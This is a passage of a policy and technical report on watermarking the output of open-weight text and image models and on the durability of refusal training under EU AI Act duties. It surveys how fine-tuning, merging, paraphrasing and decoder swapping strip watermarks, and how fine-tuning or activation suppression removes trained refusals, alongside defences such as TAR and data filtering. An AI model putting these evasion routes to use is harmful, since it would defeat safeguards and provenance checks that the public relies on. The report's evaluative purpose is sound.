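Nobody in these experiments was trying to remove the watermark. It probably weakens because ordinary text does not favour green tokens, so training on that text gradually reduces the model's preference for them. Shekhar and colleagues found evidence for something like this. They trained an adapter on a model marked with OpenStamp but left the output layer, which holds the watermark, unchanged. Detection still collapsed, because the changed inner layers shifted probability towards tokens that carry less evidence of the mark.

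The table lists the main results for training on web text. Conditions differ between studies, so only the two methods that te Lintelo and colleagues put through the same training can be compared directly.

| Watermark and model | Tested by | Further training | Length of texts | False positive rate | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list, Llama-2-7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | All weights, 500 steps | 200 tokens | 5% | 99% | 35% |
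| Distilled green list, Llama-2-7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | All weights, 2,500 steps | 200 tokens | 5% | 99% | 22% |
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | Shekhar and colleagues | Adapter, 500 steps | 64 tokens | 1% at most | 95% | 29% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | Shekhar and colleagues | Adapter, 500 steps | 64 tokens | 1% at most | 85% | 12% |
| Distilled green list, OLMoE | te Lintelo and colleagues | Adapter, 1,000 steps | 300 tokens | 1% | 90% | 17% |
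| Secret experts, OLMoE | te Lintelo and colleagues | Adapter, 1,000 steps | 300 tokens | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| Secret experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | te Lintelo and colleagues | Adapter, 1,000 steps | 300 tokens | 1% | 92% | 66% |

The OpenStamp figures look worse than what Bakshi and colleagues report for their own method, which faded more slowly than its rivals under similar training. The test explains part of the difference. Shekhar and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, about a short paragraph, and flagged a text only if the marked model was at least 100 times as likely as the original to have written it. That rule guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 100 on the original model's texts, but it produced no false alarms in 500 texts for either model, so it was stricter than necessary. Most marked texts still scored higher than unmarked ones after the training, so longer texts or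 a lower threshold would probably have caught more of them. Even so, a mark that can be detected only over several pages would be missed in most of what people post online.

The secret experts held up best, and te Lintelo and colleagues report that most of the drop in detection came in the first 500 steps, after which it levelled off. This is a real improvement on the distilled green list, where detection fell to 17 per cent under the same treatment. But about a third or more of marked texts still escaped detection after a modest amount of training with an adapter. Nobody has reported how the secret experts fare when someone retrains all the weights.

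Averages also hide differences between kinds of text. Gloaguen and colleagues noticed that a mark fades fastest on the kind of text a model has been retrained to write. Bakshi and colleagues found an example when they fine-tuned marked copies of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. On news-like text, detectors still caught every passage marked with OpenStamp and 95 per cent of those marked with the distilled green list. On answers to users' instructions, detection fell to 70 per cent for OpenStamp, 30 for GaussMark and 9 for the distilled green list. A chatbot's output consists mostly of such answers, so a watermark can pass a test on news articles after it has largely disappeared from what people ask the model to write.

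Scharff and colleagues found the same in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning it on German or mathematics reduced detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the fine-tuning subject and 28–40 per cent on other subjects.

Scharff and colleagues were mainly interested in merging, which people use to combine the abilities of two models. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, merging a marked model in equal parts with its unmarked original reduced detection of the distilled mark to 50 per cent. To counter this, Scharff and colleagues temporarily blend the student model with the unmarked original in random proportions at each training step, and train the student so that the blend still writes marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, with no noticeable loss of quality.

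Their success suggests that developers can train a watermark to withstand a particular kind of change if they can imitate that change with little computation. Fine-tuning is harder to imitate than averaging, since it takes many steps and could use any data. Gloaguen and colleagues instead simply used more data, distilling the watermark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with about 9 billion tokens of text rather than the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84 per cent of texts, compared with 73 per cent for the standard version, a modest gain for more than 200 times as much distillation data.

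A firm that fine-tunes a marked model for its own service and then checks the mark, as EU law requires, will often find that the mark no longer works. Its easiest remedy is to add a generation-time watermark on its own servers, which it could have done from the start. An in-weights watermark is therefore most useful when people run an unmodified or merely compressed copy of the model on their own machines, with no such firm involved.

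### Secret originals and unmarked alternatives

Detection with OpenStamp requires the original output layer, which the developer must keep secret because anyone who had it could quickly swap it for the marked one and remove the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues accept that their method cannot be used for models whose original weights are already public. They have published marked versions of four popular open models, which are useful for research, but anyone who wants an unmarked version can download the original.

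The expert watermark has the same weakness, because anyone with the unmarked weights could compare the two files and see which experts had changed. Te Lintelo and colleagues designed the method for companies whose weights have been stolen, and those companies have good reason to guard their unmarked copy. A developer that publishes openly must keep the unmarked copy private from the start. That is feasible for a new model but too late for models whose unmarked weights have already been downloaded, whichever method the developer uses.

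Secrecy also affects who can check a text. Checking for a distilled green list takes only the key, so a developer could in principle give the key to a trusted newspaper. With OpenStamp or the expert watermark, the checker needs the secret weights, so in practice the developer has to run the detector as a service. Even a developer that gave its model away and never meant to run servers would need some for detection, and each check would take a pass through two versions of the model.

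Unmarked models would remain available even if every developer started marking tomorrow. Christ and colleagues prove that removing their watermark involves a trade-off with text quality, assuming the attacker's abilities are limited. They note that without such an assumption, the attacker could ignore the marked model and train a new one. The assumption is reasonable for a proof, since training a good model is expensive, but in practice the attacker doesn't need to train one because good unmarked models are free to download.

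Even if the leading developers of open models marked all their future releases, people could avoid the mark without accepting the worse text of older, unmarked models, because they could use an older model to paraphrase a newer one's output. Te Lintelo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small and freely available model, paraphrase marked texts. Detection fell to 35 per cent for OLMoE and 57 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the paraphrases stayed close to the originals in meaning. OpenStamp resisted paraphrase better in its own tests, but nobody has yet tested paraphrase combined with fine-tuning, and a forger could easily do both.

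### Small and old test models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and some of it from old ones. Gloaguen and colleagues, Bakshi and colleagues, and Shekhar and colleagues all ran tests on Llama-2-7B, which Meta published in 2023. Te Lintelo and colleagues went furthest beyond small, old models, testing eight that range from 7 billion to 141 billion weights and include the recent Qwen3.6. But they tested the effect of fine-tuning only on the two smallest.

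It is hard to say how a model's size would affect its watermark. A large model costs more to fine-tune, so fewer people may do so thoroughly enough to erase a mark. But a more capable model may concentrate its probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark. Scharff and colleagues suspected this kind of effect when training on mathematics made a model's answers to mathematical problems harder to mark. The expert watermark was also weakest on Qwen3.6, at 88 per cent, and te Lintelo and colleagues note that in models with many experts each token reaches a secret expert less often.

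The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that developers can embed watermarks in open weights, chiefly to trace models, but that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". Methods published since then are better, but that judgement still fits them. A developer could now mark a new text model so that most people who run it unaltered, or only compressed, produce text that is detectable at a length of a few hundred tokens. No published method reliably preserves the mark when someone trains the model further, even if they are not trying to remove it.

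## Marking images, audio and video from open models

Images, audio and video have more room for a mark than text does. Software can slightly change millions of pixel values in an image without anyone noticing, and the image file can also hold metadata. The mark can therefore be signed metadata, a watermark that separate code adds to the finished work, or a watermark that the model's own weights produce. The EU's Code of Practice requires both metadata and a watermark, but signatories may choose how to produce the watermark.

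That choice matters little for a hosted service, because its operator runs every step. With an open model, only a mark in the weights is sure to come with the download.

### From noise to a saved file

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image models, first makes a picture in a compressed form called a latent. A large network, the denoiser, turns random noise into this latent over many small steps, guided by the prompt. A smaller network, the decoder, then converts the latent into pixels, which the program saves as a file.

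Some watermarks are patterns hidden in the random noise from which a model generates an image. A detector recovers the pattern by running the generation process backwards. This suits a company that chooses the noise on its own servers. A user who has downloaded the weights can start from ordinary random noise instead, so *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls such marks ineffective against anyone with full access to the model.

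### Signed metadata and the key problem

The main standard for signed notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The Code of Practice names no standard, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says only C2PA meets the Code's criteria.

The software writes a statement, such as that AI made the picture, and computes a short digest of the picture. It signs both with the developer's private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the picture or the statement has changed.

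A signature cannot keep the note attached to the picture. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) write in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A watermark or fingerprint can sometimes lead back to a stored copy of the lost note, and *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) benchmarks open-licence tools that do this for images, audio and video. But somebody has to run the database of stored notes, and the program that makes the pictures has to send it a record of each one, which a hosted service can do easily but an offline program cannot.

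Signing is also much weaker on a user's own computer. If every copy of the program contains the same key, anyone who extracts it can sign anything in the developer's name. People who want to pass off an AI picture as real don't need the key, since they can leave the note off. A real photograph with a valid signature marking it as AI-made is more worrying. An official photographed taking a bribe could circulate such a copy and dismiss the original as a fake. The developer could withdraw the key, but that would also cast doubt on pictures that honest users had signed with it.

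The developer could instead issue a different key to each installation, which would limit the damage from any one key. It would then need a server to issue the keys and would hold a list of installations, which many people who run models privately would dislike. Alternatively, the developer could keep a single key on its server and sign pictures on request. The key would be safe, but the server could not easily determine whether a picture came from the model or from a camera.

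The Code exempts local programs only from keeping the signing key secret, so signatories must still attach signed metadata. This is useful for ordinary users, because websites that read C2PA metadata can label their pictures automatically. When a picture is disputed, however, a signature from a local program is little more reliable than the word of the person who ran it.

### Watermarks that separate code adds

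*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's image watermark, in which one network changes the pixels of a finished picture and a second network reads the change. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the watermark's robustness to common edits above 99 per cent. It also lists Video Seal, an open tool that adds a watermark to finished video, and this watermark can withstand recompression and clipping. Sound can be watermarked in the same way, by slightly changing the recording. Watermarking matters more for sound because a cloned voice on a telephone call comes with no file, and so no metadata.

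Stamping a watermark on a finished picture is the easiest way to mark the output of an open model, since it works with any model and needs no further training. But the stamping code runs after the model has finished the picture, so a local user can get an unmarked copy without any skill by using any program that leaves out the stamping step. The optional watermark for FLUX.2 [dev] is stamped on afterwards in this way.

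Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs both used an open-source watermarking library in some of their models. The library includes code for both adding and reading the mark, so anyone can check a picture for it or add it to a genuine photograph.

A public detector also lets a forger check whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues allows signatories to publish the detector's specification, release it as software or run it as an online service, and says they should protect the detector where open access would weaken the mark. An online service hides how the detector works but lasts only as long as someone pays for it. The Code therefore says that a company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities, so that they can still check older pictures.

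When a picture has no mark, the alternative is forensic detection, which looks for traces that image generators leave by accident. The Code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters did not consider the methods mature enough in June 2026.

### A signature in the decoder

*The Stable Signature* (2023) introduced an early way to make the weights produce the mark. The developer first trains an extractor, a network that reads a string of bits from a picture, and then fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor reads the same chosen string in every picture the decoder produces. A second training goal keeps these pictures close to those from the original decoder. The denoiser does not change. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics card and uses fewer than 500 images.

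A typical signature has 48 bits. If the extractor reads an unmarked picture as 48 random bits, at least 41 of them will match the signature by chance in about one in three million pictures. A detector that requires 41 matches can therefore tolerate seven misread bits, which allows for some compression and cropping. Text watermark detectors have far higher false alarm rates, usually 1 per cent or more.

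A company that supplies customers privately can give each one a decoder with its own signature. *The Stable Signature* found that when two customers average their models, the bits on which their signatures agree remain readable and the others become random. This method cannot identify who is using a publicly downloaded model, because everyone receives the same file.

The mark is hard to train out of the decoder but easy to avoid. In *The Stable Signature*'s tests, further training to erase the signature damaged the pictures before it made the bits much harder to read. But the decoder is a separate part, and Kung, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *AngelFingerprint*, consider a marked one easy to detect and replace. Any unmarked decoder that fits the same model can replace it, and a developer that has already published one cannot take it back. Text watermarks that depend on secret originals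 have the same problem.

Later work has improved the training but not removed this weakness. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes training the decoder to copy an existing watermark's pattern, not only to produce images from which the extractor can read the mark. With both this method and Stable Signature, pushing the training too far made the mark easier to read in unedited images but harder to read in edited ones.

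### What customisation does to built-in marks

People often customise image models with a LoRA adapter that adds a style, a character or a face. These adapters usually change the denoiser but not the decoder, so a signature in the decoder should survive them. A mark in the denoiser is much harder to remove, because the denoiser does most of the image generation, but customisation changes the weights that carry the mark.

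Wang and colleagues tested AquaLoRA, which hides a message in the denoiser, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a style adapter on pictures from the Japanese cartoon *Naruto*, and the message became unreadable after fewer than 100 training steps.

AngelFingerprint, a method from September 2026, lasts longer. It hides a numerical summary of the editing instruction in pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 3. An extractor reads the summary and picks the closest match from 200 candidate instructions. It chose correctly for 86 per cent of pictures. Kung and colleagues then trained a new adapter on 20 pictures, as a hobbyist might, and the share identified correctly fell to 75 per cent after 100 training steps and 57.5 per cent after 300.

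This rate is far above the 0.5 per cent expected by chance, but it was still falling when the test ended, and other researchers run such tests for 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Resizing a picture also damages the mark badly, and many websites resize uploads. The mark weakens privacy too, since anyone with the extractor could learn roughly what a user had asked for.

Compression does less harm, as with text. Storing the AngelFingerprint model at 8 bits per weight made no difference. At 4 bits the extractor was right only about half the time, but the pictures were also ruined. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) describes a mark for models trained by flow matching, the method behind Stable Diffusion 3. Every hidden message survived when the researchers compressed the marked part of the model to 4 bits. After 1,000 training updates to the whole model, 6 per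 cent of messages survived, compared with 96 per cent when the researchers trained only the marked part. This suggests that changes elsewhere in the model caused most of the loss, much as Shekhar and colleagues found with a text watermark.

Some marks survive far more training, but they serve another purpose. SleeperMark hides a message in an image only when the prompt begins with a secret trigger. Training ties the message to the trigger and separates it from what the model has learned about subjects such as cats, so teaching the model a new style barely affects the mark. WatermarkDM also uses a secret prompt, which produces a preset picture. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both alongside its own method, which runs a private classifier on the model's pictures of cats and dogs. The tests put each marked model through 2,000 steps of adapter training and set the false alarm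 rate at one in a million.

| Mark and model | Further training | Result | Marks ordinary pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AquaLoRA, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Style adapter | Unreadable after fewer than 100 steps | Yes |
| AngelFingerprint, Stable Diffusion 3 | Adapter, 300 steps | 57.5% of instructions matched, down from 86% | Yes, when the model edits them |
| WatermarkDM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Adapter, 2,000 steps | 0% detected, down from 88% | No |
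| SleeperMark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Adapter, 2,000 steps | 99.6% detected | No |
| Cert-LAS, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Adapter, 2,000 steps | 100% detected | No |

The two durable methods, SleeperMark and Cert-LAS, let a model's owner show that someone else's service runs on its model. Neither helps a newspaper find out whether a particular picture is artificial. SleeperMark's watermark appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, which someone making a fake would not type. Cert-LAS tests a model by having it generate many pictures, so it cannot be used on a single one.

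Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, describe a mark that does appear in ordinary pictures. They report that it withstands common image edits and the changes to the model that they tested. But the message it carries comes from special words that a hosted service adds to each prompt to encode the user's account number. The model returns a black picture without any of these words, so an open release would have to include them to be usable. Users could then encode any account number, including someone else's.

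All these results concern users who are not trying to remove the mark. Qi and colleagues found that a weight change aimed at SleeperMark's weak points began to harm detection at about a thirtieth of the size a random change needed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who has the model. The realistic hope for an output duty is that a mark survives ordinary use, and so far marks in the denoiser have not survived even that.

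### How many image systems marked their output

The best evidence on the adoption of marking predates the EU's duty. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues selected 50 image systems, mainly from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. They added ten from Hugging Face. Five were widgets (prompt boxes on a model's page) for the most downloaded open image models that offered one, and five were popular Spaces (small apps that developers host on the site).

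They made at least two images with each system, one of "A PhD student" and one deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and C2PA records, ran the available watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

| How people reach the system | Tested | Marked some or all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 10 | 8 |
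| App or site built on another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Hugging Face widget for an open model | 5 | 0 |
| Hugging Face Space | 5 | 2 |
| App or site that does not name its model | 15 | 3 |

Nineteen systems (38 per cent) marked their output, and five of these marked only some of their pictures. Metadata was the most common method, used by 12 systems, and only eight used an invisible watermark. Nine systems added a visible label, but users could remove it in five of those, for example by paying for a subscription.

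The Hugging Face results show how easily a mark can be lost before a picture reaches the user. The five widgets ran versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, whose developers used watermarks elsewhere, yet none of the widgets' pictures had a detectable mark. Neither did pictures from a Space for FLUX.1 [dev] that the study attributes to Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face or both. By contrast, Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral, used a FLUX model and attached C2PA metadata, so whether a picture had a mark depended largely on who built the service.

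The sample is small. The true share may also be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not detect watermarks whose detectors are private and may have lost some metadata when saving images. The study covered only images, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect marking to be harder for video, audio and text.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since the duty began in August 2026. A count that autumn would have been a poor measure of compliance, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The law will not produce better figures, because Article 50 does not require providers to test their marks under a shared protocol or submit them to an independent audit, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so an authority could run it on a new sample, though it would miss any watermark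 whose developer keeps the detector private.

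## Refusals trained into the weights

The operator of a closed chatbot can enforce a refusal duty at several points between the question and the answer, but the developer of an open model can rely only on what it builds into the weights. People are more likely to remove a refusal from the weights than a watermark, because a refusal stops them from getting what they asked for, while few people notice a hidden mark or care enough to remove it.

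### Which safeguards come with the download

The operator of a closed service usually has safeguards in the software around the model. These filter prompts and answers, often with a second, smaller AI model, look for patterns of abuse across many requests, and ban accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) write in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls do not apply once the weights are open.

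Anyone who runs an open model can choose not to use the filters published with its weights, such as those for FLUX.2 [dev], though Tse and colleagues note that application developers can build on them. Companies that host open models for others can also run filters.

Two main kinds of safeguard come with every copy of the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse, or it can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns little of it. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, which matters a great deal when someone trains it further.

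### How refusal training works and why it comes undone

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This model will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. The developer then trains it to behave like an assistant, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

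Both methods change which answer is most likely, but they remove little of what the model learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Someone can therefore undo refusal training by making the model more likely to answer, which takes far less training than teaching it something dangerous. Some methods of removing refusals involve no training and suppress the internal activity that goes with refusing.

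*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, five of which other researchers had specially hardened, and applied nine kinds of alteration to each. For each combination, software tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was.

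Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the alterations. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special hardening reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a preliminary test, larger models were no better protected. After harmful training with an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, while their 8-billion-weight versions scored 0.81 and 0.83.

These results are more meaningful because of the limit on lost ability. Without it, the software could push Qwen3-8B towards answering everything while its score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which would make the model little use to a criminal. Even with the limit, a specific and convincing answer may be wrong, so the scores show that the refusals are gone but not that the advice would work.

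Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, and its harmfulness score averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. A typical company would probably see a smaller effect, since the researchers picked the worst of 40 settings. But a company that adapts a model for customer service may not notice if the model starts giving weapon designs, because it has little reason to ask for them.

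### Training a model to withstand tampering

In 2024 it seemed developers might be able to make safeguards last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling the model's internal response to text on a dangerous subject. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the model, as an attacker would, for 64 steps, each of which updates the weights once on a small batch of examples. Next, the developer measures how badly the safeguard failed in the copy and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack does less damage. A second training goal keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. The developer repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

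Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably has related dangerous knowledge. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5 per cent and the treated model 28.1 per cent, where guessing would score 25. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, the treated model averaged 35.2 per cent, while models with earlier safeguards recovered to between 61 and 66 per cent.

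The treatment lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting harmful knowledge. After tampering, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The treated model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

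The protection for knowledge was also fragile. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on a TAR model published by its developers, running each five times with different random seeds. For all three attacks, the best run brought the biology score back above 60 per cent. The treated model had also lost abilities that the original tests did not cover. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent, and it gave garbled answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?". On two tests of other harmful requests, it complied more often than before.

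RepNoise, another method from 2024, had a similar history. Its developers reported that a Llama-2-7B-Chat model treated with it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs left the treated model almost as harmful as the untreated one at two of the three training speeds they tried. An attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result, so one run in which the defence holds is weak evidence that it works.

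Qi and colleagues suggest stating claims about safeguards more narrowly, as the makers of safes do. One rating for safes certifies that an expert with common burglary tools could not get in within 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard withstands a given amount of training by a given method. A regulator could test that claim, whereas "tamper-resistant" alone is too vague.

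The 2026 results give little reason to expect newer methods of this kind to do better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three 8-billion-weight models, and none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, but the harmfulness scores after attack still averaged at least 0.70.

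Some defences worked against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. This could help a company whose own data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop anyone who sets out to remove the refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report defences resisting thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Tse and colleagues list other threats besides fine-tuning, including merging, compression and direct editing of the weights, and conclude that current safeguards typically fail across the range. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model,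 has done no better. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some on the full collection and some on a filtered one. The filter first looked for words linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version, for the last stage of training, passed those documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

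The filtered models showed little knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and their scores on unrelated tests did not fall measurably. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text, over as many as 10,000 steps, and the models still scored poorly on the biology questions. They also scored poorly after training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. That same encyclopaedia training quickly broke a strong safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

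This is the best published result for a safeguard built into open weights, probably because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more training than reviving knowledge it already has.

| Approach | Tested by | Model | Further training withstood | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (knowledge) | Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Most of 26 attacks, usually of 500 steps | General knowledge down 10.6 points on average |
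| TAR (knowledge) | Qi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Failed within 1,000 steps in the best of five runs | School mathematics down from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent |
| Seven defences (refusals) | Hossain and colleagues | Three models with 8 billion weights | No defence held against full-strength attacks | Small for some, nearly total for two on Llama |
| Filtered training data (knowledge) | O'Brien and colleagues | New models with 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | No loss observed on unrelated tests |

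Even so, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two professional graphics cards and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands, but argue that good data may be the real bottleneck. The biology collection they used, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a state or a well-funded group.

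Filtering training data also does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. Many applications now let a model search the web, which makes filtering less protective than it would be for a model without outside information. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person who can find the passage may not need the model.

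Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour, and this is the limit that matters most for refusal duties. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than other models. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while insulting people or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. A model that has learned to write a persuasive letter can write a threatening one, and no developer would filter out everything that teaches it to write letters. Non-consensual sexual images, which an EU ban now targets, may raise the same difficulty.

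It is also unclear whether the result would hold for larger models, and the forum post's author knows of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with a model's size. The filtered models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold conversations. The same team built and attacked the models, and the re-tests of TAR are a good reason to want outsiders to attack them too. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their own training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

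### Testing what a model can do without its safeguards

Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove their safeguards and measured what gpt-oss could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For computer security, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

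The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in the company's safety policy. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached "High" in biology and chemistry or in computer security. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

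A test like this does not rely on trained refusals, so it avoids their weak points. The browser meant that the test also included what the model could look up, which addresses the problem that O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models. The attacker in the test was capable and had OpenAI's own training software and staff.

But the result covers the model only at the time of testing, and the weights stay available indefinitely. People will later attach the same model to better tools and find better ways of training it. OpenAI also set the danger level, ran the tests and judged the outcome itself. It looked at only two subjects, so a model could pass and still write harassing messages for anyone who removed its refusals.

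The comparison with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Tse and colleagues accept that a single release does little extra harm if the model adds little to what people can already download, but they warn that small increases can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A developer that compares its model only with the last open release could keep passing while the overall danger grew.

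Few other developers seem to have tested this way at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open models ran rigorous evaluations with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues now call such tests necessary before an open release. They also recommend releasing in stages, citing GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from their co-author Z.AI. Vetted security partners tried it first, a hosted service followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

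### What Article 55 asks of open models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An open-source licence exempts smaller general-purpose models from certain documentation duties, but it gives no exemption from Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
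- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not require a model to refuse anything, but refusals are one obvious way to mitigate a risk. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that is separate from the Code on marking.

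De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised the third draft of the Code because some of these duties make little sense once the weights are public. Protecting weights from theft is useful only until the developer publishes them, and a developer cannot monitor what strangers do on their own machines. He also argued that requiring developers to prevent modification is technically infeasible. According to Özcan and colleagues, the final Code acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release. It encourages developers of open models to concentrate on putting safeguards in place before release, documenting their models clearly and telling later users about the risks.

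The final Code also calls for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and takes into account how the developer plans to distribute the model. The operator of a closed model can meet this standard with refusals, filters and bans. The developer of an open model cannot count a refusal that disappears after a few hundred steps of training. It can instead show that the model, with its refusals removed, is not dangerous enough to need mitigation, or that it kept dangerous knowledge out of the model and attacks do not restore it. If it can show neither, it can withhold the weights. All of these choices depend on tests before release, so in practice the developer of an open model must test it to meet the duty to mitigate.

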